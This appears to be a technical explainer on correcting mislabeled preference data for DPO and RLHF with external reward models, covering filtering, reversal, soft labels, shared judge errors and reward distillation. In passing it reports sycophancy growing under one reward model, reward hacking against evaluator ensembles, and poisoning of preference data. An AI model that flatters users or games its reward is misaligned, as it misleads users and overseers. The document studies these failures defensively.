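This rule also covers the harder case, in which a bias towards length has reversed the labels on 700 of 1,000 pairs. The policy's own filter kept only the 700 reversed labels. An external reward model that is right on 80% of the pairs, whether or not the label is correct, agrees with 240 of the 300 correct labels and 140 of the 700 reversed ones, so 63% of the labels it keeps are correct. This set is still very noisy, but the policy learns a margin of 0.54 from it instead of −0.85, and so now ranks the responses in the right order.

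Filtering works here only because the reward model is right more often than the labels are wrong. At 70% accuracy, half of the kept labels would be wrong. If the reward model has its own length bias and ranks only 40% of these pairs correctly, it keeps 120 correct labels and 420 reversed ones. Only 22% of the kept labels are then correct, down from 30% before filtering. The reward model's overall accuracy would hardly show this. If such pairs make up 5% of the dataset, a model that is 87% accurate on the rest still scores about 85% overall.

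### Why a separate network is not enough

Reward models described as external differ considerably in what they share with the suspect labels and with the policy. The table lists them from least to most independent.

| Reward model | Random flips | Annotators' bias | Tendencies of the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network, same labels | memorizes some | learns it | often the policy's own |
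| Two networks that check each other, same labels | memorizes fewer | learns it | often the policy's own |
| Trained on a disjoint split | independent | learns it | often the policy's own |
| Trained on other annotators' labels | independent | learns it if the others have it too | often the policy's own |
| Other annotators and another base model | independent | learns it if the others have it too | partly different |

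A reward model trained on the same corrupted labels as the policy is not independent of them, even if it has its own weights. It learns the same mistaken margins as the policy and therefore rewards the policy's mistakes.

Such a network also memorizes individual labels. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 subsets of a preference dataset. Each pair appeared in 20 of the subsets, so they could compare how the models ranked a pair with and without having trained on it. For the vast majority of pairs in both datasets they tested, the ranking matched the recorded label more often when the model had trained on the pair. A reward model's agreement with a label it has trained on is therefore weak evidence that the label is correct.

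The models also learned shortcuts specific to each dataset. One dataset contained responses from 21 language models, and which model wrote a response influenced the reward model's performance most. In the other, the reward models appeared to memorize a trait of users who had joined in a second recruitment wave. A second network would easily learn label errors that correlate with features like these. *Command A* (2025), a report on the language model of that name, describes memorization so heavy that reward models collapsed on a second pass over the same data.

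A separate reward model trained on corrupted labels can still catch random flips that it has not yet memorized. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary reward model on data in which 40% of the preference labels were randomly flipped. Among the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 78% had flipped labels, compared with the 40% expected in a random selection.

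### Two models that review each other's data

Zhang and colleagues mainly propose collaborative reward modeling, which trains two reward models side by side on the same labels. At the start of each pass over the data, the method sorts the pairs by margin, so that both models train on clear cases before close ones. In every batch, each model selects the pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on that selection. Each model therefore learns only from labels that fit the other's predictions. The method drops a fixed share of the pairs, set to 20% for data with no flipped labels or 20% flipped, and to 30% for data with 40% flipped.

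The exchange is meant to keep a model from reinforcing its own mistakes. Two networks that start from different random weights will not memorize the same flipped labels at the same time, so one may still predict the correct preference where the other has memorized a flip. The researchers tested this with 3-billion-parameter Llama models trained on HH-RLHF and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in chat, safety and reasoning where the better answer is known.

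| RewardBench accuracy | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 66.53 | 65.78 | 64.42 |
| One model that filters by its own loss | 71.24 | 70.39 | 67.56 |
| One model, sorted data, no filter | 73.72 | 72.62 | 71.50 |
| Two models with peer review, unsorted data | 75.06 | 74.11 | 72.25 |
| Full method | 77.63 | 76.19 | 74.36 |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the full method scores 9.94 points higher than an ordinary reward model. Self-review scores almost seven points lower than the full method, and lower than sorting the data without discarding any. This is good evidence that review by another model works better than self-review.

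It is less clear that the gain comes mainly from removing flips. Sorting alone provides about seven of the ten points at 40% noise, and the gain is slightly larger, at 11.1 points, when the researchers add no flips. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original labels already contain many errors. That is plausible for HH-RLHF, but a general benefit from the training schedule would produce the same result. At 40% noise, the improvement comes mostly from reasoning questions, where accuracy rises from 72 to 86%. Accuracy falls from 44 to 35% on difficult chat questions and from 71 to 69% on safety. On held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, the method gains only about one point.

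Having two models is not enough to explain the result either. Two reward models trained independently on the unaltered labels reached an accuracy of 68.79 when their scores were combined, about two points above a single model. Giving the two peers different base models made little difference. A small Llama model paired with a small Qwen model reached 78.76, while two Llamas reached 77.63 and two Qwens 77.22. Among larger models, the mixed pair scored 85.12, between the two matched pairs.

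Peer review reduces one cause of error accumulation, the memorization of randomly flipped labels, the only corruption added in these experiments. It does not protect against systematic errors that both peers learn, such as a bias towards length.

### Separate data and separate annotators

A stricter arrangement splits the preference data in two and trains the reward model on one half and the policy on the other. The reward model is then never trained on the labels it has to check, so random flips in the policy's half cannot influence it. However, each model learns from less data, and a bias that runs through the whole dataset ends up in both halves.

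Training the reward model and the policy on separate data has also weakened deliberate poisoning. In simulations in *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model that had not trained on the poisoned data rarely selected poisoned outputs until they were the majority.

Using labels from other annotators removes errors peculiar to one group of people or one set of instructions, but not habits that most annotators share, and reward models can exaggerate those habits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined this with counterfactual pairs, made by changing a response to isolate one feature, such as its length. The preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of the comparisons. On average, the biasing features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. If a reward model learns such a bias from one group of annotators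 and the suspect labels contain the same bias from another group, their errors will coincide even though the reward model was trained on none of the suspect labels.

An off-the-shelf reward model may have learned from the same labels it is meant to check, because developers reuse public preference datasets. That would place it in the first row of the table of arrangements, regardless of who built it.

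An experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) shows that protection can vary by fault. The researchers used Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained independently of the faulty models, to select which of those models' outputs to train them on next. Broad misbehavior caused by narrow training decreased in 75% of the runs. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, decreased in only 10% and tended to grow in the rest. The study did not involve corrupted preference labels, but it suggests that a separately trained reward model can reinforce a fault that its own training data rewarded.

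### Another base model

Most reward models start from a pretrained language model. If an external reward model and the policy have the same base model, they may generalize from ambiguous data in the same wrong way, and the reward model will not correct the errors they share. The base also matters when the suspect labels come from a language model, as UltraFeedback's do, because a reward model with the same base as the labeler may repeat its mistakes.

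Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) isolated the effect of pretraining in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. But when the researchers used one model to choose the best of several new responses, models from other pretraining runs rated its choices markedly lower than models from the same run did. On both summaries and dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time.

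So pretraining affects reward models in ways that accuracy on held-out pairs does not show, and models that share a pretraining run tend to make the same mistakes. Combining models from different pretraining runs worked better than combining models that differed only in fine-tuning. With the largest summarization models, the win rates were 90% and 87.3% respectively, compared with 85.3% for an average single model. Yet all members of the better ensemble still overrated some of the same features, such as summary length. They shared an architecture, a source of pretraining text and a set of preference labels, so this experiment does not measure how much an entirely different base model would help.

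Comparisons between commercial and open language models suggest that using a reward model from a different company may add less independence than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from over 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. This figure was about 2 percentage points higher when the models came from the same company, and it rose by about 5 points for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy.

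This creates a tension between the first two premises. A more capable base model will probably give developers the accurate reward model they want, but its remaining errors are more likely to match those of other capable models. This is a real drawback when a strong language model wrote the labels, and less of a problem when people did, because their mistakes are less like those of language models.

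Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the overlap in a form that one can apply directly to preference pairs. For each judge, Kohli records a 1 where it was wrong and a 0 where it was right, and then computes the correlation $\phi$ between two such lists. If two judges have error rates $p$ and $q$ and are both wrong on a share $s$ of the items,

$$\phi=\frac{s-pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

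Independent errors give 0 and identical errors give 1. The shared errors in the first example, where the label and the reward model were both wrong on a tenth of the pairs, correspond to $\phi=0.49$. For $n$ judges with an average correlation $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

The errors of nine language models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.44 on RewardBench, so the nine count as about two independent votes. If the errors of a reward model and a set of AI-written labels were that correlated, with the accuracies of 85% and 80% used earlier, 11% of the labels they agreed on would be wrong. Adding more reward models would not help much. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Kohli found that nine unanimous judges were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas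 independent judges would almost never have been. These judges were general models following a prompt, and the errors of reward models with specialized training may overlap more or less.

The evidence is mixed on whether judges from different model families are more independent. In Kohli's sentence task, judges from the same family were barely more correlated than judges from different ones, and the three most similar pairs each combined two families. On RewardBench the difference was larger, at 0.11. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, found correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. In the fact-checking experiments of *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using a model from another family did not reduce shared errors. Replacing a judge's verdicts with those of another arrangement gained 10.0 points where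 their errors were least alike and 3.0 where they were most alike. With only six arrangements, this is at best suggestive evidence that the benefit depends on how differently the models err.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) gives a better-supported reason to avoid the policy's own family. It found that every family it tested received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family, and that measured differences in quality did not account for this. A reward model built on the policy's base may therefore overrate the policy's style. Choosing a different base does not fully solve the problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that reward models may also favor the styles of model families common in their training data, and a base model can pass on its own values, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) states in its title.

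### Testing for shared errors

Developers cannot read independence off the agreement rate, which was 85% both in the example with 12% wrong labels and in the one with under 1%. Nor can they find shared errors by adding more reward models and looking at where these disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this with a short argument. Write judge $j$'s score for a response as the true quality $q$ plus an error $e_j$. For any quantity $h$ that varies from response to response,

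$$q+e_j=(q+h)+(e_j-h)$$

If the quality rises by $h$ and every judge's error falls by $h$, the scores stay the same, and so do the disagreements between judges, even though the error they share has changed. Only evidence from outside the judges can distinguish the two cases.

The natural way to get such evidence is to have trusted annotators relabel a random sample of pairs. For each pair, the developers record whether the original label was wrong and whether the reward model was, then count the pairs where both were. With the accuracies of the first example and a sample of 500 pairs, independent errors would produce about 15 joint errors, while the shared-error case would produce about 50. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. However, a class that makes up 5% of the data contributes only about 25 pairs to such a sample, so developers who suspect a particular class need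 to sample it separately.

Some overlap is harmless, because labels and reward models both do worse on hard pairs. Suppose each is wrong on 5% of the easy half of the pairs, while on the hard half the labels are wrong 35% of the time and the reward model 25%. The overall accuracies are still 80% and 85%, but both are wrong on 4.5% of pairs instead of 3%, even if neither has influenced the other. Kohli allows for this by grouping items according to how much people disagree about them, then shuffling each judge's errors within every group. The shuffle preserves the effect of difficulty and removes any other connection between the judges' errors. In the sentence task, it reduced the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty explained only a small part of the overlap.

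Mistakes by the trusted annotators also distort the test. If the label and the reward model are both right and the trusted annotator is wrong, the test counts a joint error that never happened. With an annotator who errs on 5% of pairs, the expected number of joint errors in the sample rises from 15 to 31, even though the label and the reward model err independently. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the standard of comparison looks exactly like an error shared by all judges, and they correct for it by using two standards with independent errors. For preference pairs, this would mean comparing the label with one trusted annotator and the reward model with another. Joint errors would then exceed the number expected by chance only if the label and the reward model tend to err on the same pairs.

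Two independent standards may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two learned judges from different families, whose scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Human experts would probably be better, but the experts who labeled MultiPref disagreed on half of its items, and the correction would fail if two experts shared the same bias about length.

Developers who have a particular bias in mind can test for it more directly with counterfactual pairs. For length bias, for example, they can write two versions of each answer that differ mainly in length, and have the original annotators, the reward model and careful readers each choose between them. If the annotators and the reward model both favor the longer version more often than the careful readers do, they share that bias, even if their errors are only weakly correlated across the whole dataset.

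## Using the reward model to filter, reverse or reweight labels

An external reward model can check preference labels before the policy trains on them. The policy then trains on the corrected data, usually with ordinary DPO. When the reward model contradicts a label, developers must decide whether to remove the pair, reverse its label or change its weight. These options differ mainly in how much harm they do when the original label was right.

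### Treatments of a flipped pair

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao et al., 2024) includes a pair from HH-RLHF in which a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. One response recommends a large dog bed, a throw pillow and toys. The other recommends talking with the dog and letting it say what it needs, and the dataset marks this response as better. Suppose an external reward model scores the gift ideas 2.0 and the other response 0.5. Its margin in favor of the recorded label, $m$, is then −1.5. Let $u$ be the policy's implicit margin in favor of the same label, so the plain DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$.

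The simplest treatment is to drop every pair with a negative $m$, so the policy learns nothing from the dog pair. Reversal swaps the two responses, which changes the loss to $-\log\sigma(-u)$ and trains the policy on the opposite preference at full weight.

A soft label replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a probability $q$ that the recorded winner really is better:

$$-q\,\log\sigma(u)-(1-q)\,\log\sigma(-u)$$

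One choice is $q=\sigma(m)$, which is 0.18 for the dog pair. The loss is then lowest at $u=m$, so the policy aims for a margin of 1.5 in favor of the gift ideas and stops there. This choice ignores the recorded label altogether. If labels flip at random at a known rate $\varepsilon$, developers can count the label as evidence too:

$$q=\sigma\!\left(m+\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

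With a flip rate of 20%, the label contributes 1.39, the sum is −0.11 and $q$ is 0.47. The policy then learns that the two responses are about equally good. By the same formula, reversing a label makes sense only when $m$ is below −1.39, where the reward model's evidence outweighs the label's. With a flip rate of 10%, the threshold would be −2.20 and the dog pair would keep its wrong label. These calculations assume that a margin of 1.5 means an 82% chance of being right. Reward models score on different scales, so developers would need some trusted labels to check this and rescale the margins.

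Developers can also keep the label but give the pair a smaller weight, for example $\sigma(m)=0.18$. The dog pair still pushes the policy towards the worse response, but at less than a fifth of the usual strength. Because a single label has no finite best margin, whatever its weight, the smaller weight slows the policy's movement towards that response without changing its direction.

Weights can apply to parts of a response as well. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a weighted implicit reward is

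$$\beta\sum_t w_t\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

A reward model that scores unfinished responses could supply the weights $w_t$, giving the largest weights to tokens where its score changes most. The weights determine which tokens a label affects most, but if they are positive, a flipped label still pushes those tokens in the wrong direction.

The table shows the effect of each of these treatments on the dog pair, starting from a policy with no margin between the two responses. The first push is the size of the loss's slope at zero margin.

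| Treatment | First push | Margin the policy is heading for |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.50 towards the worse response | unlimited, for the worse response |
| Drop | none | depends on other pairs |
| Reverse | 0.50 towards the better response | unlimited, for the better response |
| Soft label from the reward model | 0.32 towards the better response | 1.5, for the better response |
| Soft label from both sources | 0.03 towards the better response | 0.11, for the better response |
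| Weight of 0.18 | 0.09 towards the worse response | unlimited, for the worse response |

If the label had been right and the reward model wrong by the same margin, "better" and "worse" would be swapped throughout the table. Reversing the label would then introduce an error at full weight, while dropping the pair would only discard a correctly labeled example.

The last option discards the human label and both old responses. The policy generates several new answers to the question about the dog, the reward model scores them, and a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer form a new pair. None of the old dataset's flipped labels remain, and the policy trains on the kind of text it generates. But all the reward model's ranking errors enter the data. Gao and colleagues list published error rates of 21 to 27% for reward models on summaries of Reddit posts. A developer whose human labels have a lower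 error rate than that would make the data noisier by replacing them.

### HH-Clean and the choice between dropping and reversing

If a developer reverses every label that the reward model contradicts, all the labels match the reward model's ranking and the human labels no longer contribute anything. With the 85% accurate reward model of the earlier example, 15% of the labels would then be wrong. Dropping the contradicted pairs instead would leave only 4% of the remaining labels wrong, but would remove 29% of the data. Reversal is therefore most attractive when developers can restrict it to pairs with unusually strong evidence against the label.

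Yeh and colleagues found such pairs in HH-RLHF by counting how many of eight reward models, all high scorers on RewardBench, agreed with each label. They then drew 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of agreement, and had three annotators judge each pair and explain their choices. The annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both bad. Where no reward model supported the label and the annotators also rejected it, 64% of the pairs were plain labeling mistakes. Pairs with two bad responses were common in the harmlessness part of the dataset, especially where only one to three reward models supported the label.

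The resulting recipe, called source-aware cleaning, reverses a label when all eight reward models contradict it and drops harmlessness pairs whose label only one to three of the models support. It leaves all other pairs unchanged, including those where the disagreement seems to reflect taste. The recipe reverses about 7% of the dataset and drops about 8%, as calculated from the published shares. The cleaned dataset is called HH-Clean.

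The researchers trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on HH-Clean and on the original data, then had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers to 100 prompts. The model trained on HH-Clean won or tied 77% of the time. With three other training methods, the figure was 71 to 73%. These results count every tie as a success, and with only 100 prompts, the 77% has a margin of error of about eight points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

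In a second evaluation, another reward model from RewardBench, which had not been on the committee, scored each policy's answers to the full test set. The policy trained on the original labels averaged 5.30, and the one trained on HH-Clean averaged 7.32. The researchers also tried simpler rules, in which a single kind of judge decided which pairs to drop or reverse.

| Judge and rule | Score after dropping | Score after reversing |
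|---|---|---|
| Committee, no supporters (7% of pairs) | 5.49 | 6.00 |
| Committee, at most three supporters (26% of pairs) | 7.14 | 7.40 |
| One reward model, every contradicted label | 7.22 | 6.96 |
| GPT-4o, every contradicted label | 6.53 | 5.86 |
| Eight models trained on the same labels, weakest 10% of pairs | 5.80 | 5.41 |

Reversing the labels worked better than dropping the pairs when the committee chose them, but worse when either single judge did. This would make sense if a single judge's disagreements with the labels are wrong too often to justify reversal. The elaborate recipe did no better than reversing every label with at most three supporters, so the 160 hand-checked pairs added little by this measure.

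The last row is meant to show the advantage of outside judges over models fitted to the suspect labels. Those models changed only 10% of the pairs, so the fairest comparison is with the committee's result with 7% changed. In that comparison, the outside judges did better at reversing labels and slightly worse at dropping pairs. The gap to the best scores is larger, but much of it may come from changing more pairs.

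The evaluation also favors the committee somewhat. The reward model used for scoring comes from the same leaderboard as the committee and may share its biases, so it might give higher scores to a policy that learned them. The researchers report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but they tested each model on its own dataset's test labels. The increase shows that the cleaned labels are easier to predict, but not necessarily more correct.

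The committee was also not fully external. According to the paper's appendix, five of the eight reward models had trained on HH-RLHF, the dataset they were checking, and seven were built on Llama or Mistral models. The single reward model in the table was the committee member that agreed most with HH-RLHF's labels, which is a strange reason to choose a model for checking them. Training on a flipped pair makes a reward model more likely to favor the flipped label, so the committee probably missed some errors. This bias also makes the evidence against a label stronger when all eight models disagreed with it.

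### Judges fitted to the labels they check

Researchers were reversing labels before many outside reward models were available. In early 2024, Wang and colleagues used ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF to sort its training pairs by the models' average margin $\hat\mu$. They split the sorted pairs into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest groups ranked validation pairs with below-chance accuracy. Those trained on the next two groups were about 50% accurate, and those trained on the remaining groups learned useful preferences. Reversing the labels in the two lowest groups improved the models trained on them.

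The same result would be expected if those labels were honest minority opinions. The two lowest groups consist mostly of pairs whose labels contradict what ten models learned from the dataset as a whole. A model trained only on these exceptions will do badly on validation pairs from the same annotators, and reversing their labels turns them into more examples of the general pattern. The better evidence that the labels were wrong is that GPT-4, which had no part in training the ten models, also rejected most of the labels they contradicted most strongly.

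Wang and colleagues tried two gentler corrections as well. Label smoothing fixes $q$ at a constant just below 1, so the model never becomes fully certain of a label. An adaptive margin changes the loss for a new reward model with margin $\Delta$ to

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-\hat\mu)$$

If the ten models had given the dog pair an average of −1.5, a new reward model starting from $\Delta=0$ would learn from it with a weight of 0.18 instead of the usual 0.50. A clear pair with an average of 3 would get a weight of 0.95. The strongest pairs needed smoothing because, when a reward model trained on the top tenth alone, its loss quickly fell to zero while it picked up superficial patterns.

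The researchers then used the corrected reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning, without the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With the uncorrected reward model, the policy moved away in sudden jumps late in training, whereas with the corrected ones it moved away steadily. In GPT-4's evaluation, the policies trained with the corrected reward models were clearly better on harmful prompts but only a little better on ordinary requests for help.

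Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) took the same approach further in *RLTHF*. They trained one reward model on all the human labels in a dataset and reversed every label that the model gave a negative margin. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. To justify this step, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on each version of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the trained models' responses to about 4,000 test prompts with those of the model before preference training.

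| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF win rate | TL;DR win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Reversed where the reward model disagreed | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The gain on HH-RLHF is too large to be due to chance, while the gain on TL;DR could easily be due to chance. So a reward model trained on the suspect labels can be useful, presumably because it catches scattered errors that conflict with the dominant pattern. Like a policy that filters its own data, it cannot catch errors that are part of the pattern, such as a common bias towards length. A policy trained on the resulting labels might still win more comparisons, especially if the model that judges them also favours long answers.

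### An audit of public datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used the reward model FsfairX to inspect five public DPO datasets. The largest, TuluDPO, has about 273,000 pairs from many sources. The others were UltraFeedback, a mixture called ORPO, the human-rated HelpSteer, and Code-Preference-Pairs, in which the rejected programs contain deliberately inserted bugs. The researchers checked whether FsfairX scored the preferred response higher in each pair. In four of the datasets, it did so for only 70 to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher on the code dataset, as one would expect with planted bugs.

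The researchers describe FsfairX as independent, but its training data included UltraFeedback, and TuluDPO contains many UltraFeedback pairs. FsfairX was also one of the eight models behind HH-Clean, so its judgment is external for only some of the audited labels. Training on UltraFeedback probably inflated its agreement with that dataset's labels, yet it still contradicted at least a fifth of them. To avoid relying on one reward model, the researchers compared its margins with those of a second, Skywork, on two datasets and found similar overall distributions. This is weak reassurance, because two models can contradict the same share of labels without contradicting the same ones.

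The researchers also tested dropping the contradicted pairs on its own, using another dataset, HelpSteer3. They trained a Llama and a Qwen model with DPO on the full data and on two filtered versions, then evaluated them on two collections of benchmarks. Removing the pairs that FsfairX contradicted raised the scores by 0.3 to 0.5 points, a small gain, but one that appeared for both models on both collections. Keeping only the pairs with the largest margins, roughly the top 40%, lowered the scores by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This stricter filter should have left fewer wrong labels, so the loss must come from what else it removed.

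### The objection that filtering fails against random flips

In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue for cleaning preference data without an external model. They object that a teacher model is costly and may rank responses wrongly in some domains. They also cite Gao and colleagues' finding that such filtering does not work on randomly flipped labels.

The original experiment does report this, but its filter was an unusual one. Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model $r^*$ to compute a confidence for each pair,

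$$c=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)\big)$$

and kept only pairs with a confidence above some threshold. With random flips, the noise rate in the remaining data was the same at every threshold, so filtering brought no benefit.

The filter must have taken $y_w$ in the formula to be the response that the gold model preferred, regardless of the label, because Gao and colleagues state that a threshold of 0.5 removes nothing. A wrong label in this experiment was one that contradicted the gold model, so if $y_w$ were the response that the label favors, every flipped pair would have a confidence below 0.5 and that threshold would have removed them all. The filter therefore removed pairs whose two responses were close in quality, without checking whether the label agreed with the gold model. Random flips are just as common among pairs that are far apart in quality, so such a filter cannot reduce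 the proportion of flipped labels.

The same filter worked well against errors that fall mostly on close pairs. A threshold of 0.8, which removes every pair with a gold margin below 1.39, discarded more than half the data, but the policies still improved on both tasks and at every noise rate. Developers could expect somewhat less improvement in practice because they would have to estimate the margins with an imperfect reward model.

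The finding thus applies to one filtering rule and does not carry over to reward models that check labels. A reward model with independent errors contradicts most random flips, and even the ordinary reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on flipped data gave most of those flips a high loss. Direct evidence for an external judge is limited, because the studies of HH-Clean and the public datasets examined naturally occurring errors and did not add random flips.

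The point about domains is stronger. All eight committee members agreed with 42% of the labels in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF but only 22% in the harmlessness part, where their verdicts also matched the three annotators less well. Pairs in which both responses were bad account for some of this difference, but reversing harmlessness labels based on one reward model would still be risky. It is safer to measure the reward model's accuracy separately for each kind of prompt and use it only where it does well.

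Scoring the labels takes a modest amount of compute. Seven of the committee's reward models each scored all of HH-RLHF within 5 hours on a single graphics processor, and the largest took 20. The whole committee needed at most 55 processor-hours, compared with 24 for one DPO run on faster hardware. A single small reward model would need much less compute than the training run.

### What filtering removes along with the errors

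Reward models do worse on hard pairs, so they also contradict correct labels more often there. In the earlier example, the reward model is wrong on 5% of the easy half of the dataset and 25% of the hard half, and the labels are wrong on 5% and 35%. Dropping every contradicted pair discards 5% of the correct easy labels and 25% of the correct hard ones. Hard pairs shrink from 50% of the dataset to 39%, and 15% of the remaining hard pairs still have wrong labels.

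The gap between easy and hard pairs can be larger than this. Every member of the HH-Clean committee chose the better answer at least 96.9% of the time on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, but on the difficult ones their accuracy ranged from 76.8% to 50.7%, and the weakest member did about as well as guessing. A filter based on that member would discard about half of the correct labels on such questions.

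Training needs these pairs because the policy learns distinctions from them that it would not learn from obvious cases. Gao and colleagues found that a confidence threshold of 0.99, which keeps only pairs with a margin above 4.6, made the policies worse for every type and rate of noise. They attribute this to the amount of data lost. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of pairs also matters. They compared ten groups of equal size, and the group with the strongest preferences did not produce the best reward model.

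Filtering can also remove whole kinds of prompts. Liang and colleagues give the example of a question meant to teach a model to avoid occupational discrimination. If its label is wrong, filtering removes the question along with the label. Reversing the label or generating new responses would keep the question in the data.

Djuhera and colleagues ran into this problem when they combined their five datasets into a new one. Their first version kept a pair only if the prompt was well written and not very easy, FsfairX agreed with the label, and the preferred response scored above a cutoff. For most of the datasets, the cutoff removed the lowest-scoring quarter of these responses. The result had 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO. A Llama model trained on it averaged 54.16 over 14 benchmarks, barely above the 53.96 it reached with TuluDPO, and it did worse on following instructions, competition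 mathematics and programming.

The researchers found that the filter had removed too many reasoning questions and requests for information. They added back 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs, then 3,000 pairs of the missing kinds with prompts of only average quality. The added pairs still had high scores or labels that FsfairX supported. Restoring these 20,000 pairs raised the Llama model's average to 56.04, a gain about nine times as large as that from the original selection. For a Qwen model, the original selection gained 0.9 points over TuluDPO, and the restored pairs added another 1.6.

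The score cutoff may be part of the problem. The Bradley-Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. A reward model may give low scores to every answer to a certain kind of question, and a fixed cutoff would then remove those questions even if all their labels were correct. A filter that uses only the margin avoids this mistake.

Developers can send difficult pairs to human annotators instead of discarding them. Yeh and colleagues suggest that annotators recheck labels that every reward model contradicts, and that more annotators review pairs on which the reward models disagree. In Xu and colleagues' procedure, GPT-4o first labels the dataset, and a reward model trained on those labels ranks the pairs by how well its preferences match the labels. The procedure reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly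 and sends the next most doubtful pairs to human annotators. A new reward model then trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the pairs whose labels seemed reliable, and the cycle repeats.

On HH-RLHF, this raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data. In another run, which started from the labels of the smaller GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% with human labels, but only to 75.7% without them. A reward model fitted to the suspect labels could find doubtful pairs, but it could hardly improve on its own training data without new information. Adding human labels raised accuracy to only 75.8% when the researchers neither repeated those labels nor left out the doubtful pairs.

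The "human" labels in these experiments were the ones that Xu and colleagues had corrected with their first reward model. That correction removed many of the judgments that did not fit a learnable pattern, which makes the labels unusually easy for another reward model to predict. Accuracy would probably be lower with real annotators, who would make new mistakes on the difficult pairs that the procedure sends them.

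## Training the policy to match the reward model's scores

When developers use a reward model only to drop or reverse labels, the policy still trains on labels that record only which response is better. A margin of 0.1 between two responses' scores gives the same label as a margin of 5, so most of the information in the scores never reaches the policy. Developers can instead use the reward model's margins as the training target, either in place of the labels or alongside them.

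### The distillation loss

In reward distillation, developers score two responses to the same prompt with a reward model $r$ and train the policy until its implicit margin equals the reward model's margin. Fisch and colleagues measure the gap with a squared error, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=\Big(\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]-\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

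For the mislabeled pair about Christmas presents for a dog, the target is the reward model's margin of 1.5 in favor of the gift ideas. An untrained policy has a margin of 0 and a loss of 2.25. The loss falls to zero at a margin of 1.5 and rises beyond it, so training does not push the margin past the target. Under DPO, if a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

The formula contains no label. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of both margins, so the square of their difference stays the same. A flipped label in a preference dataset is equivalent to this swap, so it has no effect on this stage of training. It can still do harm earlier, if the reward model learned from it.

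Because the loss needs no labels, developers can apply it to any two responses. Eight responses to one prompt make 28 pairs but need only eight scores from the reward model. Fisch and colleagues point out that developers can compute the scores once, before training, and that scoring a response is much faster than generating one. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy, since nobody needs it after training.

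Scores also handle ties better than labels do. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung et al., 2024) found that the two responses had equal scores in about 17% of the UltraFeedback pairs examined. DPO would still treat one response as the winner, while a distillation target based on those scores would be zero.

The squared error is one way to measure the gap. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) leaves the choice of distance open and shows that many existing methods, including DPO, are special cases. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) explains that soft labels computed from the reward model's margin also belong to this family. Soft labels and the squared error have the same target margin.

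The squared loss and the soft-label loss differ in how strongly they correct the policy when margins are large. Suppose the reward model's margin is 8 and the policy's is 4. The squared loss has a slope of 8, but the soft-label loss has a slope of only 0.02, because both margins mean near-certainty. A single absurdly high score would therefore distort the policy much more under the squared loss. Soft labels seem safer for a reward model that occasionally produces such scores.

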